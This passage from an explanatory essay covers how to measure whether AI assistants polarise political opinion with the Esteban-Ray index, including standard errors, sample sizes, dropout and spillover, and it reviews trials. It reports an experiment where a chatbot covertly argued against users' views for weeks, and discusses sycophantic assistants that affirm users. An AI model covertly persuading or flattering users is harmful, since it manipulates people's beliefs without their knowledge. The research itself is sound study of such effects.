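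The researchers have to calculate one index from all the members of each arm, rather than average the treatment's effects on individuals as researchers usually do. If the assistant moves equal numbers of people from 5 to 2 and from 5 to 8, its average effect on opinion is zero even though the index rises. The effect of a move on the index also depends on where everyone else is. Moving one per cent of the arm from the middle to the two ends adds 0.016 to the index when 20 per cent of people are in the middle, and 0.022 when only 10 per cent are.

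This also complicates the usual correction for people who ignore the encouragement. Suppose half of the assistant arm never opens the assistant, and those people end the year at 42/16/42, like the control arm. The other half must then be at 48/4/48 for the whole arm to be at 45/10/45. The index for a population at 48/4/48 is 1.387, so the effect on actual users is 0.264. Doubling the difference between the arms, which would be correct for an average, gives only 0.238. Researchers therefore have to correct the share of people at each position before they calculate the index.

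### Sampling error

A panel is a sample, so some of the difference between the arms will be due to chance. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another.

Duclos and colleagues worked out how to estimate their continuous index from a sample. For each person, they estimate the density of opinion at that person's position, raise it to the power alpha and multiply it by the person's average distance from everyone else. The estimate is the average of these results. They also derived its standard error, and the same reasoning gives a rule for separate groups, which suit whole-number ratings better. A person at position i affects the index by:

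cᵢ = (1 + α) × sᵢ^α × aᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ^(1+α) × |yⱼ − yᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the average distance from position i to everyone in the arm. The first term is the antagonism this person feels, increased because their presence also strengthens the identification of others in their group. The second term is the antagonism everyone else feels towards them. The standard error of the index is the standard deviation of c across people, divided by the square root of the number of people.

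In the assistant arm, c is 3.95 for people at either end and 1.76 for people in the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.66. With 500 people, the standard error is about 0.03. The standard error of the difference between two such arms is about 0.04, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of 0.119 runs from about 0.04 to 0.20. The researchers could conclude that the assistant raised polarisation, but could estimate the size of the increase only roughly.

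Researchers can also estimate the error by resampling. They draw 500 people at random from each arm's 500, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the arms. After they do this several thousand times, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the differences is the confidence interval. They must keep each person's January and December answers together in the draw, because the two are related.

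Income researchers can usually be more precise. Duclos and colleagues used samples ranging from about 1,800 households in Luxembourg to 66,000 in the United States, and found that about 90 per cent of the differences between countries were statistically significant.

### How many people it would take

The table shows how many people each arm would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The numbers apply if the control arm ends at 42/16/42, as in the example, and the assistant moves additional people from the middle to the two ends in equal numbers.

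| Additional people who leave the middle | Effect on the index | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 0.119 | 480 |
| 3 in 100 | 0.057 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.018 | 21,000 |

The effect in the first row would raise the standard deviation of opinions by about 0.10, roughly the rise that Hewitt and colleagues found after a ten-minute conversation. If months of ordinary use had the same effect, a test with a thousand people would be large enough to detect it.

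The effect could be much smaller, because people normally choose what they discuss with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides the best evidence. The researchers built their own chatbot platform, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms. In one arm, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two arms used the unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

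Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert arm never encountered the topic. Other issues would have come up even less often, since 0.3 per cent of conversations on the platform were about immigration and 0.04 per cent about abortion.

If ordinary use similarly reduced the effect on the index to a tenth of 0.119, each arm would need a hundred times as many people, or about 48,000. That comparison may be too pessimistic for a sycophantic assistant, which could respond to every political remark a user makes. But it shows why a null result from a few hundred people would be weak evidence against an effect.

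Surveying people repeatedly before the study starts can partly make up for a small sample. The researchers in the basic income experiment adjusted for several characteristics recorded before the treatment, including six earlier measurements of each person's opinion on basic income. With 2,566 respondents, the standard error was 0.018, about half of what a simple comparison of the arms would have given. Achieving the same reduction with a larger sample would have taken about four times as many people.

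Imperfect compliance, by contrast, increases the sample needed. In *Prompting Democracy*, Galasso and colleagues (2026) planned an experiment on an Italian website where citizens draft policy proposals with or without an AI assistant. They calculated that they needed 393 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, but 614 if assignment changed the behaviour of only 80 per cent of people. The same adjustment raises the 480 in the table to about 750, or to more than 900 if a fifth of participants also drop out.

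Recruitment is difficult too. Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit the 3,160 participants in the basic income experiment. About 16 per cent of the participants were registered Republicans, compared with 31 per cent of all voters in the three states covered. The index depends on the relative size of the camps, so having too few people from one side can distort both the starting value and the effect. Researchers can correct known imbalances by giving under-represented people more weight when calculating each group's share.

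### What to fix in advance and what to report

The researchers should publish their choice of groups, alpha and issues before they see any December answers. The choice of groups alone can decide whether the index rises or falls, and alpha can matter almost as much. In the income surveys of 1989 to 1992 that Duclos and colleagues used, the United States was the third most polarised of 21 countries at an alpha of 0.25, but the thirteenth at an alpha of 1. It would be sensible to choose one value for the main test, such as 1, and report the results for other values alongside it.

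Choosing issues after seeing the data is just as risky. If the assistant has no effect and the researchers test 20 unrelated issues at the 5% level, they should expect about one significant result by chance. They could instead name in advance a few issues that users often discuss with the assistant and a few that they rarely do. An effect found only in the first set would suggest that the conversations caused it.

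The registered plan for the basic income experiment was careful, but it did not specify how to divide five-point answers into support and opposition. The researchers listed this among six deviations when they published. Without the registered plan, nobody would have known about that decision.

Four other measures guard against misreading the index:

| Measure | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
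| Average opinion | Overlooking a shift of the whole arm towards one side | At 50/10/40 the index is 1.230, close to the 1.242 at 45/10/45, but the average falls from 5 to 4.7 |
| Spread | Taking a fall in the index for moderation | If a quarter of each end group in January moves one step outwards, the index falls from 1.056 to 0.760, but the standard deviation rises from 2.68 to 2.93 |
| Partisan gap | Assuming that the camps are the parties | At 45/10/45 the gap is zero if both parties are equally split, and 5.4 steps if they are fully sorted |
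| Affective polarisation | Assuming that stable opinions mean stable feelings | People can grow more hostile to the other side while every rating of the charge stays the same |

A bar chart for each arm would show how many camps there are.

### People who use several assistants

Many people in the control arm will already use another chatbot. Random assignment spreads them evenly between the arms, so the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of adding one more chatbot to whatever people already use. If the other chatbots affect opinions in the same way, the difference between the arms could be close to zero even when chatbots polarise people.

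Akbulut and colleagues checked for this in their study of personalisation. They asked participants how often they used AI elsewhere, then repeated their analyses with the answers included. Only 4 of 71 estimates changed their level of statistical significance, and no effect of personalisation became or stopped being significant at the 5 per cent level. The check did not cover which other chatbots people used or whether they discussed politics with them. A polarisation study would need to ask about both.

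Researchers could also try to replace people's usual assistant. The basic income experiment asked existing AI users to bring a document, written by their usual chatbot, that described their preferences and instructions. This made switching easier and gave the new chatbot some of the old one's information about the user. Researchers could instead pay current users to stop using an assistant for several months. This would show the effect of giving up an assistant, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting to use one.

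### Users who influence non-users

Someone in the assistant arm may repeat the assistant's arguments to a friend in the control arm. If the friend finds them convincing, both arms change and the estimated effect is too small. The estimate could also be too small if the friend reacts against the arguments, because the control arm could then polarise too.

Assigning whole towns or universities to one arm keeps most friends together. It also makes the estimates less precise, because people in the same place tend to have similar opinions. With 20 participants per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their opinions, the researchers would need roughly twice as many people (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). They would still have to calculate the index for all the towns in an arm together. If everyone in one town is at 2 and everyone in another is at 8, the index is zero in each town but 1.5 for the two combined.

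Researchers could also measure the spillover directly by giving a fifth of participants access to an assistant in some towns and four-fifths in others, then comparing the people without access in the two kinds of town. Any difference would show how an assistant affects people who don't use it, which matters for claims about a whole country.

### Dropout

Participants drop out of long studies. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, 527 people took part in the first session and 350 in the second. Kim and colleagues kept 82 per cent of their participants for a month.

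Dropout biases the comparison if different kinds of people leave each arm. Suppose the assistant has no effect, so both arms end at 42/16/42, but half of the middle group in the assistant arm (8 per cent of that arm) stops answering. The index for the remaining members is 1.271, so the researchers would report an effect of 0.148. This false effect is larger than the real one in the worked example.

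In the basic income experiment, 81 per cent of each arm answered the final survey. Equal response rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because one arm could lose moderates while the other loses the same number of people with strong views. The researchers also tested whether the characteristics of respondents differed between arms, and found no sign that they did. A study of polarisation could also compare the arms' January index using only the people who stayed until December. If the values differ, dropout has probably distorted the final comparison too.

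### Updates during the study

The assistant may change several times in a year, and earlier audits found that different versions of Grok treated liberals differently. Researchers can keep one version running throughout the test, but by the end they may be testing a product that nobody else uses. If they let the assistant update, they measure the combined effect of all the versions.

Staggered starting dates would help separate the effect of a model update from the effect of using the chatbot. Suppose half of the participants join in January and the other half in April, each with their own control group, and the company releases a new version in late March. The April group uses only the new version. If its index rises more over its first three months than the January group's did, the update is a possible cause, although political events may also have differed between the two periods.

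In the basic income experiment, the researchers kept the instructions fixed but changed the platform. After five weeks, only a third of people in the covert arm had encountered the topic, so they added an economic news story and suggestions for conversations. They made the same additions in every arm, which kept the comparison fair. If a company ran a test whose control arm had no access to the chatbot, its updates would reach only the other arms.

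### Proposed, unfinished and completed studies

The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* comes close to the design described here. It would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to three arms for six months. One arm would get free access to an assistant under ordinary settings, another would get the same assistant instructed to present several perspectives and avoid affirming any one view, and the control arm would get no access to the assistant. Participants would answer surveys at the start, after three months and at the end.

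The arm with balanced instructions would help researchers explain any increase in polarisation. If ordinary access increased polarisation compared with the control arm and balanced access did not, the assistant's default behaviour would be the likely reason. In the proposal, greater extremity under ordinary access than under balanced access would support the sycophancy explanation. That comparison alone would be ambiguous, because the balanced assistant might have made people more moderate while the ordinary one had no effect.

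The main outcomes are affective polarisation and a combined measure of positions on policy issues. The combined measure could stay the same while users split into camps, but researchers could use the same answers to calculate the Esteban-Ray index for each of the eight to ten planned policy areas. The study's size is a greater limitation. With 200 to 300 people per arm, and opinions distributed as in the worked example, it could reliably detect only effects on the index of about 0.15 to 0.18 or more. Earlier measurements of each person's opinion would lower that threshold.

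Two larger trials are under way. In one, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, Eke and colleagues (2026) planned to recruit about 3,000 university students in Benin around the presidential election of April 2026. They encouraged students in two of the three arms to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp as much or as little as they wished, and gave one of those arms a fact-checking service as well. The third arm received no intervention. They measure policy positions before and after the treatment, which lasted about six weeks, so the index could be calculated if the answers use suitable scales. Their registration lists no results yet.

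Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, registered a trial in Latin America with 12,000 people in 20 groups. The groups receive different AI tools and news reports, and the researchers track their attitudes for several weeks. Each group would have about 600 people, so the precision of any estimate will depend on which groups the researchers can combine. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

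The basic income experiment is the nearest completed study, but participants in every arm used a chatbot, so it cannot show the effect of ordinary use compared with no use. Its covert chatbot also opposed the user, whereas the fear is about assistants that agree. But longer trials of assigned use are feasible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and some could choose any topic. No published study appears to combine months of ordinary use, a control group without the assistant and an Esteban-Ray index of political opinions.

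### What existing data could show now

Researchers can already calculate the index for shorter experiments. The public data from Hewitt and colleagues are the best starting point because they include individual ratings and a control group. About 255 people discussed each topic, while 85 in the control group talked about travel. If opinions were distributed as in the worked example, the margin of error for one proposal would be about ±0.16. Calculating the index separately for each proposal and averaging the results could reduce it to about ±0.05, provided the errors for the 12 topics are largely independent.

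Small samples inflate the index, because chance makes some positions more crowded in the sample than in the population and the formula gives extra weight to crowded positions. If opinions were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the true index would be 0.33, but samples of 255 people would give 0.34 on average and samples of 85 would give 0.36. The smaller travel group would therefore look more polarised even if the conversations had no effect. Comparing how much each group's index changed from before the conversations to after them removes most of this bias.

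*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. It randomly assigned people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or an internet search. It measured belief in misinformation on seven-point scales, as well as political beliefs and signs of extremism. With the individual answers, researchers could test whether chatbot users' answers clustered more than those of people who searched the web.

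The openly persuasive conversations in the basic income experiment would provide a test of the index. They moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, each towards the other side. Calculating the index from the same participants' ratings immediately before and after the conversation would help show whether the participants gathered in the middle or scattered across it.
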